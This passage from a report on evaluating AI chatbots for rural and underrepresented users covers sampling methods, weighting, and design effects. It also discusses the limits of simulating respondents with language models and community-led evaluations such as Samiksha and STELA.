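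Even for IndicConformer, error rates ran from 5% in one district of Gujarat to 55% in one district of northern Karnataka. Error rates were much lower in southern Karnataka than in the north, although people in both areas mostly speak Kannada. The researchers suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi has shaped the northern dialects. Neither a single score for Kannada nor a comparison of all rural Indians with all urban ones would show this difference.

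Speech recognition can also work less well for city residents who speak a regional variety. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) found that a system did worse on West Yorkshire English than on another British variety. West Yorkshire includes Leeds and Bradford, two of England's largest cities, so a developer who looked for dialect problems only among rural speakers would miss many of the people affected.

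### Separating residence from other traits

Differences in schooling, language and internet access help to keep rural people out of samples. Even among the people who are included, a simple comparison of rural and urban users mixes the effects of these differences with those of income. A developer who asks people in one country whether they can use a chatbot's answers could, for example, sort the replies by both residence and schooling.

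| | Finished secondary school | Did not finish | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban users | 80% (70 of every 100 users) | 50% (30 of every 100) | 71% |
| Rural users | 75% (30 of every 100 users) | 45% (70 of every 100) | 54% |

The share of users who find the answers usable is 17 points lower in rural areas than in urban ones, but only 5 points lower when people with the same schooling are compared. The other 12 points are associated with differences in schooling. If rural users had the same mix of schooling as urban users, 66% of them would find the answers usable.

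Rural users experience the full 17-point gap, so that figure, rather than the 5-point one, shows how much worse the chatbot serves them. If schools are scarce in the countryside, lack of schooling is one of the ways living there affects people. The 5-point figure helps explain the gap. It suggests that plainer answers would close more of the gap than adding facts about villages, and would also help city people with little schooling.

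The same choice arises with noise in speech recordings. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) removes recordings with too much background noise before comparing groups, and avoids conclusions about groups with too few speakers. Removing noisy recordings is sensible when testing whether a system handles some people's speech worse than others'. But many contributors to *Voice of India* had cheap phones and unstable connections, particularly in rural areas, and Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 10 points higher on the worst quarter of recordings than on the best. Discarding the noisy recordings would exclude from the evaluation part of what makes the service worse in villages.

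With more than two traits, researchers can estimate each one's contribution with a regression, which in its simplest form adds them up:

score = country + residence + schooling + income + language + connection

Each term is the average difference associated with one trait when the others are held constant. Including a term for country would prevent the kind of distortion that may affect the European result for rural residence. The simple form assumes that residence makes the same difference to graduates as to people who left school early. In the European data, allowing for combinations of traits hardly improved the predictions, so the assumption may do little harm there. It needs testing again elsewhere, which requires data on rural graduates and on urban people with little schooling. If nearly all the rural participants left school early and nearly all the urban ones have degrees, no calculation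 can separate the effects of residence and education.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by running experiments, because they control what a model reads. They could send a chatbot the same question in standard German and in Bavarian, tell it in half the prompts that the user lives in Munich and in the other half that the user lives on a farm, and vary the user's occupation independently. Comparing the replies would show how the model responds to dialect, place of residence and occupation separately. Such an experiment can measure how a model treats different users, but not whether actual farmers find its replies useful.

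For values, the main obstacle is missing data. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) combines surveys from 155 countries. Among people interviewed since 2013, the surveys record urban or rural residence for 80%, income rank for 42% and internet use for 17%, so at most 17% of respondents could have all three recorded. Latinobarómetro records settlement size instead of classing places as urban or rural, and the paper's lowest dividing line is 40,000 inhabitants. The least urban group in Latin America therefore includes towns that the UN's common method would count as urban, and a study that treated this group as rural could miss a disadvantage that exists only in villages.

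## Choosing an inclusive sample

When existing surveys group villages with towns of 30,000 people, an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot suits villagers has to ask villagers directly. The usual advice is to recruit a representative sample, but researchers use "representative" in at least three senses, and a sample that meets one may not meet the others.

### What "representative" means

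In opinion polling, a representative sample is a miniature of the population. If 60% of adults live in the countryside, about 60% of the sample should too, and the sample's answers should come close to those of the whole population. According to a guide from SAIIA, a South African research institute, such a sample requires researchers to select people at random instead of letting them volunteer, and to give every citizen an equal and known chance of selection.

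A sample that matches the population's proportions may include too few people from small groups to tell us much about them. If 2% of adults speak a minority language, a random sample of 1,200 will include about 24 of them, and an estimate based on 24 people can easily be off by 20 percentage points. "Representative" can also mean that the sample includes enough people from each group to report on each one separately. This usually requires giving small groups a larger share of the sample than they have of the population.

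Other researchers want a sample to cover the range of views or circumstances, so that each important one turns up at least once. Far fewer people can be enough for this. If one user in ten would notice some problem with a chatbot, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen users notices it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

or 72% for 12 people and 96% for 30. Such a sample can show that a problem exists but says little about how common it is.

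In *Diversity in Study Participants and a Critique of the “Representative Sample”*, Sarkar (2024) doubts that small studies should try to be representative. The most common sample size in studies at the CHI conference is 12. Sarkar's research group ran four studies of programming and data analysis tools, each with 15 to 24 participants, and recruited between a fifth and a half of them from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Japan. Most countries had only one or two participants. Sarkar sees a paradox in researchers accepting that the members of a group are not all alike, yet asking one Kenyan to represent Kenya, because they then look "through" that person to an imagined group.

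Sarkar suggests that researchers "present" diverse people instead, by describing what their particular participants did. Even one unexpected observation can cast doubt on a general theory, as happened with the Müller-Lyer illusion. Sarkar is not entirely satisfied with this answer, because a lone participant can become a token, and researchers may value people from poorer countries mainly for ideas that improve products for richer countries.

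Sarkar writes that the word "sample" implies a homogeneous population. The argument is convincing for a study with one Kenyan in it, but not for large random samples, which survey researchers need because people differ.

The right sense depends on the purpose of the evaluation:

| Purpose | What the sample needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a figure for everyone | a miniature of the population | the share of all adults who could use a government chatbot's answers |
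| Compare groups, or hold each to a minimum standard | enough people in each group | whether at least 75% of rural users find the answers usable |
| Discover problems nobody has thought of | a wide range of circumstances | how someone who never went to school might misunderstand medical advice |

### From the target population to one person

Afrobarometer's *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2025) describes a procedure that reaches rural people in countries where many are offline. The network's last completed round covered 38 countries, according to African Wireless Communications' *Afrobarometer launches Round 11 data collection* (2026). An evaluator could use the same procedure to select raters.

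The design starts with a target population. Afrobarometer aims to cover citizens aged 18 and over, but leaves out people in prisons, hospitals and student dormitories, as well as areas that are too dangerous to visit. A chatbot developer might include foreign residents and 16-year-olds, since they use chatbots too. People who don't use chatbots yet are a harder case. A company measuring its current customers' satisfaction can reasonably leave them out, but a government that plans to offer a chatbot to everyone can't, since some of them may have stayed away because the answers don't suit them.

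The next step is to find a sampling frame that includes people without internet access. Afrobarometer uses the national census, which divides a country into small enumeration areas and gives the population of each. If the census is more than about five years old, Afrobarometer's partners obtain projections that allow for different growth rates in towns and villages. They also record how the census defines "urban". Where no usable census exists, researchers can build a frame from recent satellite images. A handbook from MIGNEX (2023), a migration research project, explains how to divide an area into clusters, identify the dwellings, estimate the number of households and check the estimates.

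Researchers then stratify the frame by dividing it into groups and drawing from each one separately, so that chance can't leave any of them out. Afrobarometer stratifies by region and by urban or rural location. Its standard sample is 1,200 people, eight in each of 150 enumeration areas. Each stratum gets areas in proportion to its share of the country's adults, so if the towns of one province have 10% of the adults, they get 15 areas and 120 interviews.

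Regional strata also help to cover differences in language and history. *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* (Gueyap Kounga, 2026) uses Afrobarometer data to compare Cameroonians living near the old boundary between British and French rule. People on the English-speaking side were 22 to 26 percentage points more likely to trust traditional leaders than those on the French-speaking side. A sample of rural Cameroonians that came mostly from one side would misrepresent the other.

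Researchers can't stratify by gender or education in the same way, because a map doesn't show who lives in each house. For gender, Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* has interviewers alternate between men and women from one household to the next. For education, an evaluator could use census figures to sort areas by average schooling before drawing the sample. The evaluator may also have to seek out rural graduates and city residents with little schooling, since a proportional sample may contain few of either.

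Even a proportionally stratified sample includes few people from small groups, so researchers sometimes oversample them. Afrobarometer has conducted extra interviews in the Tuareg-populated regions of Mali and on the islands of Zanzibar. It defines these extra samples by area rather than ethnic group and keeps the records needed to weight the results back to the population's proportions.

Oversampling makes the national figure less precise. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a UN handbook, Kalton, Brick and Lê imagine a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another. Surveying 1,000 people in each region gives equally precise figures for both, but the national figure is only as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,471 people.

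Finally, the researchers draw villages, then households, then one person from each household. They select villages in proportion to their population, so a village of 2,000 people is four times as likely to enter the sample as one of 500. Because they interview 20 people in each chosen village, a resident of the larger village is only a quarter as likely to be interviewed once it has been chosen. These two differences cancel, so the size of a person's village doesn't affect their overall chance of selection.

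Within each selected area, Afrobarometer randomly draws a starting point, then households, and then one person in each household. Interviewers can't just talk to whoever opens the door, because that would favour people who are at home during the day. Choosing one person per household creates a smaller distortion, because once a household is in the sample, someone who lives alone is certain to be chosen, while someone who lives with three other adults has a one in four chance. Weights can correct for this.

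Afrobarometer's *Surveys and methods* says that people choose the language of the interview, which usually takes about an hour. To evaluate a chatbot this way, interviewers would have to bring a device and read the answers aloud to people who can't read. This may be close to how those people would use a chatbot in practice, with a relative or neighbour reading the screen, though it differs somewhat from using one alone.

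### How many people to ask

For a simple random sample, the number of people needed for a given margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

where p is the share who give some answer. The number is largest when p is one half. A margin of 5 points then requires 385 people, and so does every group for which the evaluator wants that margin. The size of the group hardly matters unless it is very small. With 1,200 people the margin is 2.8 points, the figure Afrobarometer gives for its national results.

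But people in the same village tend to hold similar views, so 20 interviews in one village are less informative than 20 spread across the country. Kalton and colleagues express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which a sample has to grow to keep the same precision:

design effect = 1 + (people per village − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

The intra-cluster correlation measures how alike people in the same village are. It is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone in a village gives the same answer. Kalton and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.05 as examples of small but real correlations. The table uses a correlation of 0.05 and a margin of 5 points for rural people.

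| People per village | Design effect | People needed | Villages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.95 | about 750 | 38 |
| 10 | 1.45 | about 560 | 56 |
| 8 | 1.35 | about 520 | 65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 385 | 385 |

Interviewing 10 people per village instead of 20 saves about 190 interviews but adds 18 villages, so it is cheaper only if reaching another village costs less than about ten or eleven interviews. The calculation also assumes the same number of interviews in each village. In an example from Kalton and colleagues, five places supply 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households, and the design effect is 2.25 although the average is still 20 per place.

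Answers to some questions are much more highly correlated within a village. Kalton and colleagues mention access to a clinic, which is the same for everybody in a village. Whether people can follow a chatbot's advice to see a doctor may depend on the village in the same way. With a correlation of 0.3 and 20 people per village, the evaluator would need nearly 2,600 people, so it would make more sense to visit more villages and ask fewer people in each.

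Afrobarometer's 2.8-point margin of error does not account for clustering. With eight interviews per area and a within-area correlation of 0.05, the margin would be about 3.3 points, though stratifying the sample may offset some of the increase.

Comparisons need larger samples than single figures do. If an evaluator has the equivalent of 385 random people in the city and 385 in the countryside, each figure has a margin of error of 5 points, but the difference between them has a margin of 7. Margins are also wider for groups within the rural sample. Of 750 people in 38 villages, about 375 would be women, and the margin for them would be about 6 points.

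A large number of ratings can also come from a small number of people. One person's ratings tend to be similar, as neighbours' opinions do, because a strict rater tends to give low scores throughout. If the correlation between one person's ratings were 0.3, 1,000 ratings from 100 people, ten each, would provide only about as much information as 270 ratings from 270 different people.

### What weights can and can't do

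Many evaluators already have an online panel that is mostly urban, and weighting looks like a cheap way to fix it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 raters live in cities, in a country where 60% of people are rural. To restore the right proportions, each of the 100 rural raters counts as 60/10 = 6 people and each urban rater as 40/90 ≈ 0.44. The effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly chosen people who would give the same precision, is

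(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (100 × 6² + 900 × 0.44²) ≈ 265

The weights increase the margin of error for the whole country from about 3 points to 6, assuming that opinions vary about as much in cities as in the countryside. The figure for rural people is still based on 100 individuals and has a margin of about 10 points.

A more serious problem is that the 100 rural raters may not resemble other rural people. Suppose 80% of city people find a chatbot's answers usable. Suppose also that one in five rural people is online, and that 70% of them find the answers usable, but only 40% of rural people who are offline would.

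| | Share who find the answers usable |
|---|---|
| Online panel, unweighted | 79% |
| Online panel, weighted to 60% rural | 74% |
| Whole population | 60% |

Weighting removes only about a quarter of the error, because it makes each rural internet user stand for five others who might have judged differently. It cannot correct a panel that has no rural members.

### What a small team can do

Few research groups can visit 38 villages. Afrobarometer sends out teams of four interviewers and a supervisor. If each team finished one enumeration area a day, its standard 150 areas would take 150 team-days, not counting travel.

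Remote interviews are cheaper but can exclude people with poor equipment or connections. In one of Sarkar's studies in 2022, the researchers ran 17 sessions with people from outside WEIRD countries and could use the data from only five. Many African participants joined by phone, which was the only computer some of them had, but the software didn't work on phones. Others had weak connections or lost power. The recruitment firms, which earned a commission for each completed session, repeatedly offered replacements. Accepting them would have kept up the number of Africans in the study but replaced people who had poor connections with people who had better ones.

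One affordable option is a purposive sample, in which researchers choose people whose circumstances differ in ways that could matter. For a medical chatbot, a team might visit three villages at different distances from a hospital and talk to ten people in each, including some who can't read, some who care for children and some who speak a minority language. The team could report that several people misread the dose in an answer, and why, but couldn't use the sample to estimate what percentage of rural people would.

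A small random sample can reveal a very large failure. Suppose a team tests 30 city people and 30 villagers, ten from each of three villages chosen at random, and finds that 90% of the city people can use the answers but only 40% of the villagers can. Even allowing for clustering, chance would account for a gap of only about 25 points. The true gap could be 30 points or 70, but the team would have good reason to delay the release.

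Evaluators could also ask to add questions to a survey that is already planned. For example, Afrobarometer's national partners may add up to 15 questions about their own country. That is enough to test a handful of short answers, if the partner agrees and respondents will accept a longer interview.

When none of this is possible, a team can narrow its claim to match the people it reached. It can also publish results by group at no extra cost. A developer with 900 urban and 100 rural raters can report a separate result for each group, with margins of error of about 3 and 10 points. Anyone who needs a figure for another country can then weight the two results by that country's urban and rural shares.

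### Asking a model instead

Silicon sampling appears to avoid this expense. Researchers give a language model a description of a person, such as a 52-year-old farmer with six years of schooling, and ask it to answer as that person would. They repeat this for thousands of imaginary people and treat the answers as survey responses.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, against the European Social Survey. The models answered 42 questions on behalf of 685 real respondents in each of 30 countries. The full descriptions of these respondents covered 20 traits, including education, income and the type of place where they lived.

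Within countries, the models' answers were almost unrelated to the real people's answers. The typical correlation was at most 0.028, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical calculation from five demographic traits. When Wang ran Qwen twice, 95% of the variation it produced within countries was random. Telling the model that someone lived on a farm therefore did little to make its answers more like that person's.

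The models did better at ranking countries, mostly because the descriptions named the country. When Wang gave Qwen only a person's age and gender, the typical correlation between its country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. But averaging the figures for a country's neighbours, which requires no language model, gave a correlation of 0.55 and came much closer to the actual figures. Both models date from 2024, so newer and larger ones might do better.

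In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) asked whether a simulated population includes people like the real ones. A simulation can get the total for every question right and still contain nobody who, say, is strictly religious and also wants higher taxes on the rich. They had six models answer 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated one, and they took the distance that 95% of respondents fell within. They then divided it by the same measure among the real respondents themselves:

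coverage gap = distance from real to simulated people / distance from real people to each other

A second sample of real people would score 1. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. A crude program that drew each answer separately, in proportion to the real totals, scored 1.16 and 1.25. Because it had access to the real answers, it serves only as a point of reference. Some models produced too many typical people, while others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. For three of the models, even 10,000 simulated people did not cover 100 real people as well as another 100 real people would. More capable models came closer in some tests, but none matched a statistical method that also reproduced which answers tend to occur together.

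Silicon samples are thus a poor way to cover the range of views, at least for Americans. They could still be useful for estimating averages. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with published surveys and expressed each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people who would predict the results equally well. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 people on older surveys and 49 on polls from October and November 2026, most of which were American or Western European. On questions from the main regional surveys of Africa and Latin America, and from a collection of international surveys, the best model was worth only 13 to 17 people.

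A simulation as informative as a sample of 15 people would therefore replace about 15 of the 385 interviews needed for a margin of error of 5 points. Using more models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. All 16 together were as informative as a sample of about 25 people. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is not evidence that they are right.

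Bang and colleagues found one much more promising use. When they gave Claude Fable 5.2 the real overall result of an American poll, its estimates for groups such as women or young voters were as accurate as interviews with 163 members of each group. Without the overall result, they were only as accurate as interviews with 27. An evaluator with a good national survey might use this method to estimate results for some groups within it. But the survey would still have to include rural people, and the test covered only one American pollster. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for populations that are underrepresented online.

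There is other evidence in favour of simulation. Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is a real achievement, but a model could do the same while ignoring minorities. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always chooses it will agree with 70% of people, while two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time. The model would be the better predictor without ever choosing the life that the other 30% prefer.

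Simulation errors also tend to affect the people whom online panels already miss. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese or Christian, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *SimBench* found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it better at predicting people's answers when they agree but worse when they are divided, which is when the choice of raters matters most.

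All these studies compare models with opinion surveys. None tests whether a model can predict how villagers would rate a chatbot's answers, which could be harder because the ratings may depend on local conditions. For now, simulation may help evaluators try out a questionnaire or sharpen a national estimate, but it can't replace rural raters. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which presents a new simulation method, likewise warns that synthetic answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

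### What to report

In a small village, a few traits may be enough to identify somebody, so authors should report broad categories and leave out details that participants would not want published. Within that limit, a paper should give the following, most of which takes a sentence or a row in a table:

- the target population, and which people the sampling frame could not reach
- how the researchers chose participants, how many they approached, and how many dropped out and why
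- the number of people as well as the number of ratings, by country, urban or rural residence, education, language and gender
- the definition of "rural"
- the language of the test, and whether people used their own device, borrowed one or heard the answers read aloud
- the number of villages or other clusters, any weights, and the effective sample size
- results for each group next to the total, with margins of error if the sample was random
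- for simulated participants, the model, version, prompt and settings, all of which can change the answers according to *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), and how well the simulation matched real people from the same groups

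## Letting communities set the questions and the criteria

Even with a perfectly representative sample, evaluators learn only about what they ask. If they ask farmers whether a chatbot's advice on pests is clear, polite and complete, nine in ten may say yes even though many of them could never afford the pesticide it recommends.

According to *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, a common flaw in large-scale rating is that raters have to fit their judgments into categories set by researchers. Anything that doesn't fit is likely to be misclassified or discarded.

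People outside a research team can influence an evaluation in several ways. They can give advice, which the researchers are free to ignore, or judge a system's outputs. They can write the questions or the criteria, and so decide which failures the evaluation can detect. They can also have a say in what happens next, such as whether a chatbot launches and who may use the data. Having one kind of influence doesn't guarantee the others. For example, online raters judge outputs without any say over the questions, and a village council could turn down a chatbot without rating any of its answers.

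### Samiksha, step by step

Samiksha is an evaluation of how well language models answer everyday questions from people in India. Karya, an Indian organisation that offers paid data work to rural and disadvantaged people, ran it with Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI governance. Karya describes it as one of the largest public, community-led evaluations of AI.

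For *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues first interviewed representatives of 14 civil society organisations in health, law, finance and education. (Their breakdown by field adds up to only 13.) Seven of the organisations already ran chatbots, and two more were developing them. The interviewers asked what people want to know, how they phrase their questions, and what makes an answer good or bad. From their notes, the researchers listed themes for each field, such as maternal health, loans, inheritance and career guidance.

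Karya then paid native speakers to write questions on these themes in Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Indian English. Trainers encouraged them to ask about things they were curious about. Language experts rejected questions that were too general, sounded like an exam or copied the examples supplied. This left 23,785 questions, about 540 for each combination of field and language. One person asked in Kannada what their village health centre offers and whether it performs surgery. Another asked in Punjabi whom to contact about a late pension.

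Seventeen models answered the questions. Native speakers rated answers from 14 of them, after the researchers had set aside three whose output was poor or inconsistent. Four language models, acting as automated judges, scored all 17. Both people and automated judges used four criteria, each scored from 1 to 3:

| Criterion | What earns 3 | What earns 2 | What earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | no problems | one problem, such as missing details or too much length | two or more problems |
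| Language | no problems | one problem, such as bad grammar or poor flow | two or more problems |
| Trust | the rater would trust the answer completely | the rater would check it first | the rater would want an expert to check it |
| Local and cultural knowledge | complete understanding of the rater's local context | partial understanding | no understanding |

A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the four criteria. For local knowledge, raters could also say that nobody would ask such a question where they live. The scoring rule records this reply as −1, and Bhat and colleagues don't say whether they left it out of the averages. If they included it, an answer with top marks on the other three criteria would score only 2.

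### What people and automated judges preferred

The models differed most on local knowledge, where the best and worst were 0.30 points apart, compared with 0.26 for language and 0.23 for content. Bhat and colleagues conclude that models which write fluent and reasonably correct answers can still differ a good deal in cultural knowledge. But the gap for local knowledge is only slightly larger than the gap for language, and the model that scored lowest on local knowledge, Aya Expanse, officially supports only two of the 11 languages. Some of the 0.30 may therefore reflect difficulty with a language such as Malayalam rather than a lack of knowledge about Kerala. The gap between models varied more by the language of the question than by criterion. It was 0.17 points in Kannada and 0.73 in Assamese.

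The individual answers are better evidence of missing local knowledge. Someone asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, and the answer recommended payment services from Bangladesh. People speak Bengali in both India and Bangladesh, and the prompt didn't mention India, so the model had no basis for identifying the user's country, but its response could have included a clarifying question. When someone asked in Kannada how insurance helps farmers after a drought or the death of livestock, the answer listed the benefits of insurance without naming a government scheme or explaining who qualifies.

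Automated judges ranked the models quite differently from people. Bhat and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of models:

tau = share of pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in opposite orders

Their result was 0.27. Ignoring ties, people and automated judges agreed on about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They disagreed most over OpenAI's GPT-5, which the automated judges ranked first and people ranked last. When the researchers showed one automated judge some examples of human ratings, it moved GPT-5 from first place to sixth.

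Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and treat it as a split between people and machines, but their figures suggest that the rating method also matters. When people compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone, GPT-5 came second of the 14 models, and first in Kannada and Telugu. The researchers found its answers long and full of jargon. Both lower the score on a form that lists faults, but someone choosing between two answers can decide that the longer one is still more useful. Answers scored alone averaged 2.57 out of 3, yet in 24% of comparisons people said that both answers were bad. The design of the form can therefore determine which model ranks highest, even when native speakers do all the rating.

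The ranking itself is of limited use now because the models date from 2025 or earlier and all but GPT-5 had openly available weights. The researchers favored open-weight models to keep their questions from leaking to developers.

### Who wrote and rated

Bhat and colleagues don't report the number of raters, their age, gender or education, or whether they lived in villages or cities. Karya's focus on rural workers and the questions that mention villages suggest that some rural people took part, but there are no separate results for them. Samiksha therefore can't show whether the models serve rural Indians worse than urban ones.

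The project's pilot, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), does describe its workers. It tested the method on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The 15 people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36. Eleven were women, all but one had studied at university, and all used chatbots regularly. The paper doesn't mention where they lived. If the main project recruited similar people, its questions came from native speakers who were younger and far better educated than most of their neighbours.

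The choice of languages also leaves out speakers of Bhojpuri and Maithili, which speech recognition handles much worse than Hindi. The interviews with organisations took place mainly in English, and the interviewers took notes instead of recording them. Both language choices favour the concerns of people comfortable in English or one of India's major languages.

The writers had real freedom within these limits, but the researchers chose the four fields. Farming is not one of them, although a panel of villagers might well have put it first. In the pilot, each person wrote the same number of questions on every topic, so the collection can't show what people most want to ask about. Examples also influenced what the writers asked. After reading one about snakebite, several wrote about rat bites.

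The pilot had real questions from the logs of a working chatbot. Workers translated 260 of them into each language, but Hamna and colleagues left these out of the evaluation because many made no sense without the rest of the conversation. They observe that the questions people wrote for the project tended to be less urgent than those users ask in practice. A model that does well on the written questions could therefore still fail someone in an emergency.

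Three changes followed from the pilot:

- Raters had struggled to judge whether an answer was accurate, so the main project asked whether they would trust it.
- Raters had almost always given top marks for relevance and completeness, so the new form asked about specific faults.
- Raters had recorded a spoken explanation for every score and found this hard and slow, so the main project kept it only for local knowledge.

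Asking about trust is fairer to people without medical or legal training, but an answer can sound trustworthy and still be wrong. Later in the project, 11 experts from six organisations discussed a small set of answers. Those who worked in health warned against suggesting yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened patients may use them as a reason to wait. An ordinary rater might trust such an answer completely. The HealthBench study in Mumbai found the opposite problem, medical criteria that ignored local conditions. A health test needs both kinds of judgment, reported separately so that a high trust score can't hide a low safety score.

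In Samiksha, community members wrote the questions and judged the answers, a much larger role than most evaluations give them. Organisations advised on the criteria, but the researchers wrote them and revised them after the pilot. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* is therefore only partly right to present Samiksha as a reversal of the usual method, in which researchers define good performance and then test for it.

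### When participants decide what "good" means

The idea of a thick evaluation comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that someone closed one eye. A thick description explains whether the wink was a signal, a joke or a flirtation, which only someone who knows the people and the place can tell. Similarly, a thin evaluation of an AI-generated picture might check whether it shows the right building, while a thick evaluation examines what the whole picture would mean to the people who live there.

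For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, researchers recruited 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Each wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. Participants first commented on the resulting images individually, then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately did not define what makes a representation good.

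Factual errors were only one of five kinds of complaint. Participants also objected to missing things, such as the beaches absent from pictures of Sri Lanka, and to details from the wrong region. Some images combined things that would never appear together, such as women in jewellery at a press club where women go to protest. Others had the wrong connotations. A Pakistani participant disliked a set of pictures in which every man had a beard, because it repeated a stereotype. A checklist for accuracy would catch a badly drawn tower but would probably miss the other four kinds of problem.

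The participants' standards also depended on place in ways an outsider could easily get wrong. One person from Kashmir explained that pictures of women in hijabs may add diversity elsewhere, but in Kashmir they show the majority. An Indian participant would wear certain clothes in her village but not in the city. In Pakistan, participants argued over whether street scenes should look clean or include stray cats and electricity poles.

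Such workshops are too small to measure how often a model fails, but they can supply the criteria for a larger test. For example, villagers might discuss what makes advice usable. If cost came up repeatedly, a larger random sample of people could then rate thousands of answers on cost.

For *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to help write rules for chatbots. They held eight online focus groups in the United States with 44 people, with separate groups for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Each group discussed sample conversations and said what was wrong with the chatbot's replies. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot rules it out because the user has worked in industry. Participants thought the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion that could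 discourage someone from studying.

The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules and compared them with rules developers published for the models Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the community rules but 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the community rules and 31% to 73% of the developers' rules.

This contrast may be largely due to what the participants read. The researchers had generated the conversations from themes of demeaning speech about each group, then removed the most offensive and the most innocent ones. People who spend 90 minutes on borderline remarks about race or gender are likely to ask for impartiality and unlikely to bring up weapons. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that preselected conversations leave gaps and that STELA was not fully participatory, since participants did not propose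 the rules or control the study's materials.

| | Samiksha | South Asian workshops | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the test material | paid native speakers, on themes from the researchers | participants | researchers, using a language model |
| Who set the criteria | researchers, with advice from organisations | participants, whose comments the researchers sorted | researchers, from participants' comments |
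| Who judged the outputs | paid native speakers and automated judges | participants | participants |
| Participants' power over a developer's decisions | none described | none described | none described |

### Who speaks for a community

The organisations that advised Samiksha were unelected. The researchers approached them by email, and each chose its own representative. Most already had a chatbot or were developing one, so they were perhaps unlikely to say that people would be better off without one. An organisation may also depend on donors whose priorities differ from those of the people it serves.

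Organisations nevertheless know things that a few individual interviews would miss. One from Nagaland, in India's far north-east, noticed that models kept recommending courses in digital skills or AI, while many young people there hoped to train for beauty and spa work in bigger cities. The organisations in the pilot also insisted that their experience could not replace asking users. They sometimes disagreed. One favoured a reassuring and slightly optimistic answer that would get a patient to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

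Patients might want to make that choice themselves, so researchers could publish such disagreements and ask patients about them. Researchers could also let residents add and remove topics before anyone writes a question. If residents replaced half of the organisations' list, that would be good evidence that the organisations had not represented their views.

When evaluators ask residents directly, local elites can dominate the meeting. If a landlord praises a chatbot, his tenants may keep their doubts to themselves. Recruitment can favour the same elites. For the South Asian workshops, researchers found participants partly through local institutions and their partners' professional networks.

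Private answers offer some protection against group pressure. STELA's participants rated each conversation alone before the discussion and again, anonymously, after it. If tenants criticised the chatbot in private but praised it in the meeting, comparing their ratings with their comments would reveal the difference. A change between the two private ratings is harder to interpret, because either pressure or a good argument could have caused it. Separate groups for women, tenants or younger people can also help, but only random selection reaches people nobody would have thought to invite.

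### Effort and pay

Participation takes work, and the same few people often end up doing it. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that developers can now produce models much faster than qualified people can evaluate them, especially in African languages. Judging a chatbot's advice takes deep knowledge of a language and its culture, and for many languages few people have both the knowledge and the time. AfroBench, which has some of the best coverage of any test of African languages, includes 64 of more than 2,100.

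The 14 models tested in Samiksha could have produced about 333,000 answers to its 23,785 questions. Raters scored 31,898 answers one at a time, less than a tenth of that number, and new models soon replaced the ones they had tested. Long campaigns also wear volunteers out. Marivate warns that global campaigns may attract members of the diaspora and well-connected speakers more than the people the technology will affect most.

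One response is to ask for fewer judgments by using item response theory, which estimates from earlier ratings which questions best distinguish good models from bad ones, so that people can concentrate on those. This saves effort when the aim is a ranking. But the method could drop a question that every model gets wrong, because it doesn't help to rank them. If all 14 models gave useless answers about crop insurance, farmers would care more about that than about which model ranked first.

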